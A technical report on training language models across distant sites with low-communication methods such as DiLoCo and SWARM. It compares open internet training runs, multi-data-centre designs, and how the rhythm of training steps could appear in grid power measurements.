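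These experiments bear on the nanochat result, in which a model trained with DiLoCo learned almost nothing from later fine-tuning. The Google team gave the same light fine-tuning to 5-billion-weight models trained conventionally and with Decoupled DiLoCo. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on school mathematics problems, against 23.8 for the conventionally trained model, and 18.6 against 21.4 on a harder version of MMLU. Scores for other languages and for programming were nearly equal. Neither model was better on every test and there was no sign of a collapse, so the nanochat failure probably came from its particular set-up. The comparison doesn't cover long rounds, though, because each fragment trained for only 24 steps between exchanges, compared with 100 steps in nanochat's main training.

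The largest experiment trained a model of 12 billion weights on eight islands in different parts of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight islands in one data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, gives the network speed as 2–5 Gbit/s and reports that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The research team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning ordinary training across these sites would first have installed faster links. The experiment is better evidence that distance barely slows Decoupled DiLoCo.

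The method's quality was slightly lower with 16 islands than with eight. Sending 4-bit values raised the loss by 0.09%, but sending 2-bit values raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2-bit values because its islands carry their rounding errors over to the next exchange.

### Splitting one model across sites

In all the methods above, each island holds a complete copy of the model. A group of chips with too little memory for that can instead hold a few consecutive layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. During the forward pass, each machine sends its activations, the intermediate results of its layers, to the machine with the next layers. During the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Developers use pipelines inside data centres too, but over slow links a machine may spend much of its time waiting for data from its neighbours.

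Unlike in DiLoCo, machines exchange data many times within every training step. The amount of data depends on the quantity of text and on the model's width, which is the number of values that describe each token between layers. For a width of 4,096 and a passage of 512 tokens, the activations take up 34 megabits in 16-bit form, and sending them over a 500 Mbit/s link takes 0.07 seconds. Tripling the width triples the transfer time, but most of the arithmetic takes about nine times as long. Chips training a larger model therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network, which *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls the square-cube law of distributed training.

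One study measured the share of time that chips connected by a 500 Mbit/s link spent computing, for layers of different sizes. A 100-millisecond delay is typical of a round trip between continents.

| Round-trip delay | Layers of BERT, a small model from 2018 | Layers with a width of 4,096 | Layers the size of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 32% | 82% |
| 10 milliseconds | 12% | 29% | 79% |
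| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 10% | 49% |

Even with very large layers, chips on different continents would be idle about 40% of the time. With a layer width of 4,096 and a delay of 100 milliseconds, placing three layers on each machine and compressing the activations to 8 bits raised the share of time the chips were busy from 15% to 72%.

Ryabinin and colleagues built SWARM on these findings. It assigns several machines to each group of layers. A scheduler sends each portion of text to the machine in the group with the least accumulated work, so a machine twice as fast gets twice as many portions. If a machine disappears, another with the same layers takes over its work. Every few minutes, a machine from the least busy group moves to the busiest one and downloads that group's weights. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures,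 this rebalancing kept the pipeline at 95.8% of its best possible speed, compared with 82.7% without it.

After the machines process a full batch, those that hold the same layers average their gradients and update the weights. SWARM therefore still synchronises at every training step, although the update can overlap with work on the next batch.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, cheap Nvidia chips that a cloud company could withdraw at any time. The model reused each set of weights in 16 layers, so it had one billion weights but needed as much computation as a model with 13 billion. It learned about as well as the same model did in ordinary training on 128 A100s. In speed tests, the 400 T4s processed 17.6 passages a second and 56 A100s processed 16.9. Together they processed 27.3, about 79% of the sum of their separate speeds. The network slowed the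 faster chips more. The A100s ran at 66% of the speed they would have reached with a perfect network, and the T4s at 92%. For a standard model, which does not reuse its weights, these figures were 32% and 46%.

Stronger compression would reduce the waiting. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) estimates that machines with home or office connections of 50–200 Mbit/s would have to compress activations by a factor of 100 to 300 to match transfer times in a data centre. Activations are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients because, as *TAH-QUANT* (2025) explains, an error in them passes through all the later layers and then distorts the gradients during the backward pass.

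Researchers disagree about whether they have solved this problem fully. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralized pipeline training well established and points to a public run that compressed its activations without loss. *ResBM* (2026) calls it a major challenge. In its longer tests, every compression method, including its own, gave a higher loss than training without compression, and for one earlier method the gap seemed to grow during training. Both papers can be right, since a public run shows that the technique works but not how good the model would have been without compression. For now, pipelines over slow links look practical but lose some quality or some chip time.

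A developer can also use a pipeline inside each island and DiLoCo between islands. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes such a design, in which machines that hold the same layers in different copies of the model exchange SparseLoCo messages. A group of machines that are each too small to hold the model can then train alongside a data centre that holds a whole copy.

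### The variants compared

Whether the chips pause together and whether the islands keep a common schedule will largely determine how much of the shared power rhythm remains.

| Method | Common pause? | Common schedule? | Can hardware differ? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DiLoCo | Yes, at every exchange | Yes | Yes, but the slowest island sets the pace | 15 billion weights, 16 islands |
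| Streaming DiLoCo | No, if transfers finish within the allowed delay | Yes | Yes, if speeds are within a few steps of each other | 4 billion weights, 2 islands |
| SparseLoCo | Yes, but short | Yes | Yes, but the slowest island sets the pace | 72 billion weights, up to 20 islands |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | No | No, each island keeps its own pace | Yes, tested with two generations of TPU | 12 billion weights, 8 islands in four US regions |
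| SWARM | Little or none, but chips wait separately for data | Yes, one update per batch | Yes, tested with T4s and A100s | 1 billion weights (computation of a 13-billion-weight model), 400 chips |

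## Training runs across distant sites

A company that links its own data centres can buy whatever network its training method needs, while an open project must rely on its contributors' internet connections, and contributors can leave at any time. The two kinds of training run differ greatly in size and in how often the chips exchange results.

### One operator with several data centres

With a good enough network, distance hardly slows even ordinary synchronous training. In *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* (2025), Nvidia describes training Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on about 3,000 chips. Half were in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The chips still averaged their gradients at every step. Each data centre combined its own gradients, the sites exchanged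 the results, and each site then distributed the final average to its chips. The software split the long-distance exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

The run reached more than 96% of the speed of the same number of chips in one data centre. Nvidia's results cover only speed, but splitting the run across sites should not affect the model's quality, because each update uses the same averaged gradient as in a single building.

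Developers have also trained commercial models on more than one cluster. Lockwood's *multicluster training* notes that OpenAI confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5, and quotes Choukse and colleagues as saying that one synchronous job can fill several data centres on the same grid. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), a design study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

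Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. This run was different because its islands did not wait for one another. Douillard reports a simulation of eight data centres in which ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s. In real tests on Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with ordinary training.

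Companies are also making the links between sites faster. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres in different regions. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. WEKA, one of the service's suppliers, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). At that speed, the gradients of a 340-billion-weight model would cross in less than a tenth of a second, so a customer could keep all the chips synchronised at every step.

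### Open runs over the internet

*Agora* (2026), a paper on open training over the internet, points out that ordinary large-scale training relies on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Open runs can't count on any of these. The table compares three open runs: INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect, Covenant-72B by Covenant AI, and Orion-100B by Macrocosmos. Cruz describes the last of these in *Orion-100B* (2026). The computation figures use the rule of six operations per weight per token.

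| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Orion-100B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 100 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Hardware | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | Up to 20 contributors at a time, most with eight B200s | 48 single A100s in five US data centres |
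| Inner steps per exchange | 100 | 30 | About 10 |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Length of an exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Share of time spent training | 82% | 94.5% | 82% |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, and only approved contributors could join. Pseudo-gradients were rounded to 8 bits, so one message was about 10 gigabytes. With a common form of all-reduce, each of 14 servers would send almost twice that amount. To finish in 8.3 minutes, each server would have to send an average of about 0.3 Gbit/s.

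Nous Research then trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on its Psyche network, again with approved contributors. Its optimizer, DeMo, exchanges a heavily compressed update at every step instead of after a long round of local training, so a run over the internet can still be synchronous. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called this the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time and announced a move "from provability to performance". Psyche would now train several models in parallel, including small experiments to find a better mix of data, and would fine-tune an existing model with 36 billion weights from ByteDance.

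Test scores help explain the change. *Covenant-72B* compares models from the open runs with models that other developers trained in ordinary clusters. In HellaSwag, one of the tests, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Operations | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 71.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
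| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 73.8 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience, after 1.2 trillion tokens | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 55.8 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 80.9 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2, 65 billion weights | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 76.0 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 79.6 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 scored slightly below LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with about 40% more computation. Consilience used several times as much computation as either model but scored below both, and its MMLU result is no better than guessing. The scores alone do not show whether Consilience did poorly because of the optimizer, the data or the fact that its training run was unfinished.

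#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B did much better, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part. After each round of SparseLoCo, every contributor uploaded its compressed update to cloud storage for the others to download, so contributors did not connect to each other directly. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by applying each to the model and measuring how far the loss fell on a small amount of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to the update's contributor with the improvement on other text. An honest update should help more with the assigned text, so this comparison catches contributors who copy someone else's work. The project used a blockchain to reward useful updates.

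On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted updates from 16.9. At least 70 took part at some point during the run. Participation was lower than planned for a time, so Covenant AI held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps to give the run longer to reach its target. At the published batch size and average participation, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions.

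*Covenant-72B* limits each contributor to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these speeds are too slow for the 70-second exchange. With the stated compression, each message is about 2 gigabytes, so one upload would take more than two minutes and downloading the messages of 19 other contributors would take about ten minutes. The times fit much better if the limits are in megabytes per second, which would mean links of about 4 Gbit/s down and 0.9 Gbit/s up. Many data centres but few homes have links that fast.

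Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Easy but lower on HellaSwag, and it used less computation than either. The results are encouraging for low-communication training, but they don't isolate the effect of the training method because the models learned from different text. Covenant AI also finished training with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included instructions, code and mathematics. Better data could have made up for some loss of quality from infrequent exchanges.

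The model also responded normally to fine-tuning, unlike the nanochat model that Acker and colleagues trained with DiLoCo. After further training on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and exercises, it scored 63.9 on school mathematics problems, between LLaMA-2-70B's chat version at 52.2 and K2's at 79.0. On a test of following instructions it scored 64.7, higher than both. Those two models were old by 2026, however, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, judged that Covenant-72B would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned on release.

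#### Smaller machines

Each Covenant contributor had to hold the whole model, and Cruz puts the price of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos instead split the model into 16 consecutive parts, each on a single A100, and ran three copies of this pipeline. Median connection speeds were 0.86 Gbit/s for uploads and 1.32 Gbit/s for downloads. To make these speeds sufficient, Macrocosmos compressed the activations passing between parts by a factor of 64, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

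Orion-100B spent 82% of its time in the training phase, but its chips also lost speed within that phase. Cruz estimates that they trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one building. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. By then it had used about one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation. The run shows that a pipeline of this size works over the internet. It can't show how good a full run would be, because a model with 100 billion weights learns very little from the 1.1 billion tokens it used.

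Training on home computers is harder still. Macrocosmos runs a live network of them, Train at Home, which Cruz describes as a demonstration that needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the company Pluralis has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights through a network of volunteers. Epoch AI gives about 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed. At that rate, exchanging full gradients at every step for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days per step and 5,000 years in all.

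### Reinforcement learning across many sites

All these runs are pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites because most of the work is inference.

The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores them. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, and these differences set the direction and strength of the update. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference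 is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralized run of reinforcement learning up to late 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and drew on more than 800 machines. The work went round in a loop:

1. A small group of training machines sent out the latest weights.
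2. The other machines used them to generate answers and returned the results.
3. The training machines discarded groups of answers that contained no useful differences.
4. They computed gradients from the rest and updated the weights, while the other machines kept generating answers with an older version.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning of this kind, the answers often come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old. This delay leaves time to send the new weights. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and sending it over a 0.5 Gbit/s connection takes about 17 minutes. The answers are text and take up very little space.

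INTELLECT-2's inference machines used four times as much computation as its training machines, partly because the training machines discarded many of the answers. Decode is also slow for the number of operations it needs, so generation takes an even larger share of the chip time than of the computation. In a run like this, most sites never compute a gradient or update a weight. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so dividing the work among sites this way is optional.

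### The gap between open runs and the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Its design study implies that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, also used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If that rate has held, the largest run at the end of 2026 has used about 5,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

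Open projects that use ordinary clusters have also advanced. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on 18 trillion tokens for a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. Huxiu's *535B大模型"直播"训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same project, lists the hardware as 11 racks of Nvidia GB200s (792 chips) and the planned computation as 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times Covenant-72B's total. Ciccone (2025) presented a plan for at least three European public institutions to train a model of 14 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens using DiLoCo. This works out at about 9 × 10²³ operations, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

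The difference in speed may be even larger than the difference in total computation. Epoch AI credited Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The published settings of Covenant-72B imply a much lower speed. Its 17 contributors each processed about 11.8 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in total. That would make the data centre more than 4,000 times faster.

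Whether open runs will catch up with frontier runs depends on the growth rate used. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, a pace that would close the gap in about five and a half years. But many of the early runs were tiny. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, computation grew eightfold, or about fivefold a year. Frontier training grew just as fast, so by this measure open runs are not catching up.

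Epoch AI considers the methods good enough for much larger runs, which it says are limited mainly by the supply of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training run at that speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the total for training GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that open networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

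Quality would suffer too if thousands of islands each held a copy of the model. Epoch AI calculates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one island to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 islands would need six times as much computation to match a centralized run. This estimate is probably too low, because the measurements stop at eight islands and the loss rose steeply beyond 16 in Horoi and colleagues' tests.

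### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

None of these limits applies to a company with several large data centres of its own. In a design study, Epoch AI examined whether such a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over many sites if no single site could supply that much power. The design uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The company would build a data centre near each plant and connect the data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

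The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. If the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them used for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. It estimates from earlier research on batch size that batches could contain up to 1.1 billion tokens before the model learned much less from the same text. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

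The sites would synchronise at every step, as in ordinary training. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that even without any overlap it would lengthen the run by only 5%. The time for an exchange is

t = L · 5 µs/km + S / C

where L is the length of the network, S the size of the gradients and C the capacity of the links. The first term is the travel time of light in the fibre, which comes to 24 milliseconds over 4,800 kilometres. In 16-bit form, the gradients of 72 trillion weights amount to about 1.15 petabits, or 1,150 terabits. With links of 6 petabits per second, sending them takes another 0.19 seconds, for a total of about 0.22.

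A capacity of 6 petabits per second is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The racks of chips alone would cost about $150 billion.

Low-communication training could further reduce the network capacity needed. With the 400-fold reduction in traffic that Douillard, Donchev and colleagues measured for Streaming DiLoCo, links of about 15 Tbit/s would be enough, roughly a ninth of the capacity that WEKA gives for the 83-kilometre link. But this would save only a small part of the budget, and the company would risk a worse model by using the method at a scale where nobody has tested it. A company that can afford the fibre therefore has little financial reason to give up synchronous steps, although it might still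 want a method that tolerates failures and mixed hardware.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power for it. Links between sites add points of failure, every site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a future training method might need more communication than long links can carry. But requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of investing in a huge supply for one customer that might fail. Epoch AI forecasts that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and that for runs above 10 gigawatts they will link sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. Even the smallest site in the 23-site design would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips, nearly 700 times the 160 chips used by Covenant-72B's 20 contributors, who had eight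 each.

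## What power meters record when training is spread out

According to Parshall, nobody had published a power measurement of a DiLoCo-style run by November 2026. The expected readings are therefore inferences from the schedule each method sets for its chips and from measurements of ordinary training. A meter on one island should still show power rising and falling with each training step, but most of that rhythm cancels out in the combined power of many islands.

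### The rhythm inside one island

Between exchanges, an island trains synchronously, so its power rises and falls once per step, as it would if it were training alone. Small islands show this pattern too. Vercellino and colleagues saw it in their fine-tuning job on as few as two servers.

An island of one chip, like those Acker and colleagues used for nanochat, is an exception. It has no other chips to wait for until the next exchange, so its step cycle should be about as faint as on the single A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

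Parshall used published logs of chip power from three jobs to represent an island of 16 H100s, which draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling. The first job ran on 16 chips. The other two ran on a single eight-chip server, so Parshall doubled their power figures. The swing is the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of chip power.

| Job | Step length | Time at low power in each step | Swing | Swing as a share of the island's load |
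|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 10.1–10.3 s | 4.4–4.6 s | 2.3–2.5 kW | 9% |
| Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights | 13.4 s | About 2 s | 7.4–8.1 kW | 29–32% |
| Training a small image generator | 16.1 s | About 11 s | 4.5 kW | 18% |

The power draw of the 16 chips in the fine-tuning job rose and fell almost in unison, with a combined swing equal to 96–97% of the sum of their separate swings. Power can dip deeply even within one server. In the second job, the swing was about 70% of the chips' rated power, although the eight chips share a very fast local network.

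None of these jobs pretrains a language model, and Parshall found no measurement of the step frequency of such pretraining on an island of this size. Published timings from open runs give a rough estimate. INTELLECT-1 took 100 inner steps in 38 minutes, or one every 23 seconds (0.044 Hz). Covenant-72B took 30 in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds (0.025 Hz). Parshall estimates that a typical Covenant-72B contributor's eight B200s have about the capacity of 18 H100s. Both step frequencies are far below the 0.3–1.7 Hz range that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches.

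A meter that takes a reading every few seconds is fast enough for such long steps, but the peak at the step frequency may be weak. If the chips compute for 38 seconds and then drop to low power for two, little of the power swing appears at that frequency. The faster ripple from processing the batch in portions may then be easier to find.

### Finding the rhythm from outside the building

Parshall also tested whether a meter farther up the line could pick out a small island. The test added the logged chip power to real recordings from three meters on Caltech's campus. The first meter covered a single building (252 kilovolt-amperes), the second a section of the campus (1.2 megavolt-amperes) and the third the main campus supply (5.5 megavolt-amperes). For each meter and season, one week of recordings established the usual fluctuations and another set the detector's threshold. The detector then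 searched two more weeks, hour by hour, for cycles of about 3 to 60 seconds.

The result depended on the wiring. Commercial supplies have three live wires, called phases. When the island drew all its power from one phase, the detector could compare that phase with the other two and cancel most of the variation that all three shared. It then found both the fine-tuning job and the 8-billion-weight Llama job in every hour, at all three meters and in all three seasons.

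If the island drew equally from all three phases, this comparison no longer helped. The detector found the fine-tuning job clearly more often than it raised false alarms only at the building's meter in March, where it found the job in 32% of hours. At that meter, it found the Llama job, whose swing was about three times as large, in every hour in winter and summer but in only 3% of hours in March. At the main campus supply, it did no better than chance on either job.

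Larger islands should be much easier to find. In an earlier version of the test, the detector found a three-phase island in 80% of hours at the main campus supply when the island's power swing was 9 to 11 times the fine-tuning job's, or roughly 21–27 kilowatts. A 1-megawatt island with 30% dips swings by 300 kilowatts, more than ten times as much, so its rhythm should be plain on a feeder line similar in size to the campus supply. This comparison applies to steps of about ten seconds. The Caltech recordings have one reading a second, too few to show steps of a second or less.

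False alarms are a serious problem for any wide search, because even one a day on each of the roughly 200,000 feeders in the United States would add up to six million a month. Parshall set the threshold to allow about 14 false alarms in the two weeks, but the number in the single-phase tests ranged from 4 to 99 because the background changed from week to week. A standard statistical threshold, which is based on the assumption that ordinary fluctuations stay the same from hour to hour, did far worse. On recordings from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it raised false alarms in at least 37 of 120 hours, when 0.12 were expected in theory.

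The tests also miss part of the signal. The logs are software readings that cover only the chips and are averaged over a second, which blurs the sharp edges of each step. Parshall says an AI wrote the appendices that report these tests.

### Adding up islands that keep their own time

A hypothetical training run draws 100 megawatts, and its power dips by 30% in every step. At a single site, the power swings by 30 megawatts. If the developer divides the run among 100 islands of 1 megawatt each, the power at each island swings by 0.3 megawatts. If the islands all have the same step frequency but begin their steps at random moments, power is rising at some islands while it falls at others.

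For N waves of equal size a and random timing, the average square of the combined size is

A² = N · a²

Pairs of islands that happen to move together add to the total, pairs that move in opposite directions subtract from it, and these contributions cancel on average. The typical combined swing is therefore √N · a, or √100 × 0.3 = 3 megawatts.

| Islands | Power of each | Swing at each island's own meter | Typical combined swing | Combined swing as a share of the run |
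|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW | 30% |
| 4 | 25 MW | 7.5 MW | 15 MW | 15% |
| 25 | 4 MW | 1.2 MW | 6 MW | 6% |
| 100 | 1 MW | 0.3 MW | 3 MW | 3% |
| 4,000 | 25 kW | 7.5 kW | 0.47 MW | 0.5% |

The combined swing varies by chance, but it is more than twice its typical value only about 2% of the time. Deeper dips raise every swing in proportion. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load at the end of a step. A single site would then swing by at least 80 megawatts, and the hundred islands together by about 8 megawatts.

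Each island's own meter still records a 30% dip, however many islands there are. If the islands are in different cities, no meter records their sum. The cancellation matters for a single facility meter that covers several islands in one building or campus, and for sensors that cover a whole region of the grid.

Islands may also have different step frequencies. The single-site run in the example has one peak with an amplitude of about 15 megawatts. A hundred islands would instead produce a hundred peaks of about 0.15 megawatts each. If these lay between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, they would be 0.01 Hz apart on average. With the 10% variation in Ko and Zhu's load model, each peak would be up to 0.09 Hz wide, so the peaks would merge into a low, broad hump. A tracker could probably follow the strongest of a few separate peaks, but it would have no narrow peak to follow in the hump.

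Ko and Zhu simulated something similar by reducing the largest run's share of a site's AI load from 90% to 60% and giving the rest to smaller jobs. The wave near 1 Hz shrank, while weaker ones near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz grew.

They also simulated how the western American grid would respond to seven gigawatts of data centres, each with its own training run. Three large sites caused stronger oscillations than seven smaller ones, as the square-root rule would suggest. However, spreading the seven sites over a wider area made the oscillations stronger. The scattered sites set off several of the grid's natural oscillations, while the clustered sites mostly set off one. A sensor that measures the grid's frequency could therefore respond to scattered sites more strongly than their combined power suggests, at least when the sites are this large.

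#### Could islands fall into step by themselves?

The square-root rule assumes that the islands do not influence one another's timing. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) examined whether separate jobs at one site could synchronize without exchanging data. A shared power limit can link their timing. When total demand reaches the limit, the site's power controls slow the jobs that are computing, so each job's pace depends on what the others are doing. The grid's frequency cannot link the jobs, because a chip's clock does not follow it.

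In the model, this link usually makes the jobs' power peak at different times. It aligns the peaks only if the controls take more than half a step to react. Nearly identical jobs are the most likely to synchronize, sometimes in several groups whose combined power peaks more than once per step. The islands of one DiLoCo run are nearly identical if they use the same hardware, so the power draw of several islands behind one power limit could in principle rise and fall together. Islands at different sites are not linked in this way. These results come from theory and simulation, and Le Roux Tardif proposes a test with two real jobs under one power limit.

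#### Runs that keep every site in step

The cancellation does not apply to a run that keeps distant campuses synchronised at every step, because their swings add in full. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* proposes a way to find such runs from the one-second power readings that grid operators already collect. It calculates how much of the variation at several substations follows a single common pattern. For N substations with equal variation and a correlation of ρ between each pair, this share is

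SI = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With three substations, SI is 1/3 if their loads are unrelated and 1 if they move exactly together. The method separated the two cases well in a simulated grid with three data centres. The paper assumes that power rises during the gradient exchange, whereas most measurements show a fall, but the index depends only on whether the loads move together. For DiLoCo islands between exchanges, ρ should be close to zero, so the index would be about the same as for unrelated data centres.

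Some of the low-communication methods that Kryś and colleagues include send much less data but still exchange it at every step, as DeMo did in the Consilience run. If a hundred sites train this way, their power draw should still rise and fall together, even over modest internet connections.

### How quickly islands lose their alignment

In basic DiLoCo, all the islands restart at about the same time after every exchange, which might seem enough to keep their steps aligned. It is not, because small differences in step length add up. If each step's length varies independently by a fraction σ, the typical timing error after n steps, measured in steps, is

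σ · √n

With the 10% variation in Ko and Zhu's model, the error reaches half a step when 0.1 · √n = 0.5, or n = 25. An island that is off schedule by half a step draws low power when it would otherwise be near its peak.

The combined rhythm fades sooner, since the islands need not be a full half-step apart for their swings to start cancelling. The aligned part of the wave at the step frequency falls by the factor

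e^(−2π²σ²n)

If the islands start in sync and their step times vary by 10%, about a tenth of their combined power swing is left after 12 steps. For 100 islands, that is 3 megawatts, the same swing they would have with random timing.

The 10% figure may be too high, since it does not come from measured step times. In the fine-tuning job Parshall analysed, about 80% of the steps varied by only 2.7–3.9%, and errors in reading the log may account for part of that variation.

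| Variation per step | Steps until the typical error is half a step | Steps until a tenth of the aligned wave is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 12 |
| 3.9% | 164 | 77 |
| 2.7% | 343 | 160 |

The length of a round therefore matters. With H = 500, the islands would be noticeably aligned for only the first 2% or so of each round if the variation were 10%, and for about the first third if it were 2.7%. In a run with only 30 steps per round, like Covenant-72B, contributors with identical hardware might still be partly aligned when the next exchange began.

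Lasting differences in speed break the alignment faster than random ones. An island that runs 1% faster than another, a difference that temperature alone can cause, is half a step ahead after 50 steps. The islands may also restart at different times, particularly if each contributor has to download the others' updates over its own connection. Parshall found that shifting servers by up to 0.3 seconds made little difference to detection when steps lasted 10 seconds or more. With one-second steps, a 0.3-second shift is almost a third of a cycle.

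*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (Zhu, Tian and Xu, 2026) simulates a 15-megawatt data centre running independent jobs, most with steps of about one second. Starting jobs at random moments within a few seconds of arrival, rather than as soon as possible, reduced the average squared power fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 67%, which shows how much alignment matters while it lasts. But the measurements cover the period from 280 to 580 seconds, and jobs with 10% independent variation would have lost their alignment long before then. The simulated jobs' timing must therefore be far more regular than Ko and Zhu's model assumes, so the result provides little evidence of how long real islands would stay aligned.

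### The slow dip at each exchange

Methods that pause training during an exchange add a second, much slower power fluctuation. In the earlier example with one-second steps, an island trains for 500 seconds and pauses for 16, so its power dips every 8.6 minutes. All the islands pause at the same time, so their dips add in full.

How far the power falls during a pause is uncertain. *PowerScale* (2026), which emulates training across 100 distant sites, assumes that a chip communicating draws 30% of the power it draws while computing, and an idle chip 15%. If chips used all the power in the 100-megawatt run and their draw fell to 30% during an exchange, combined power would drop by 70 megawatts. The exchange could therefore change combined power far more than the training steps do, since the steps of 100 unaligned islands would produce a swing of only about 3 megawatts.

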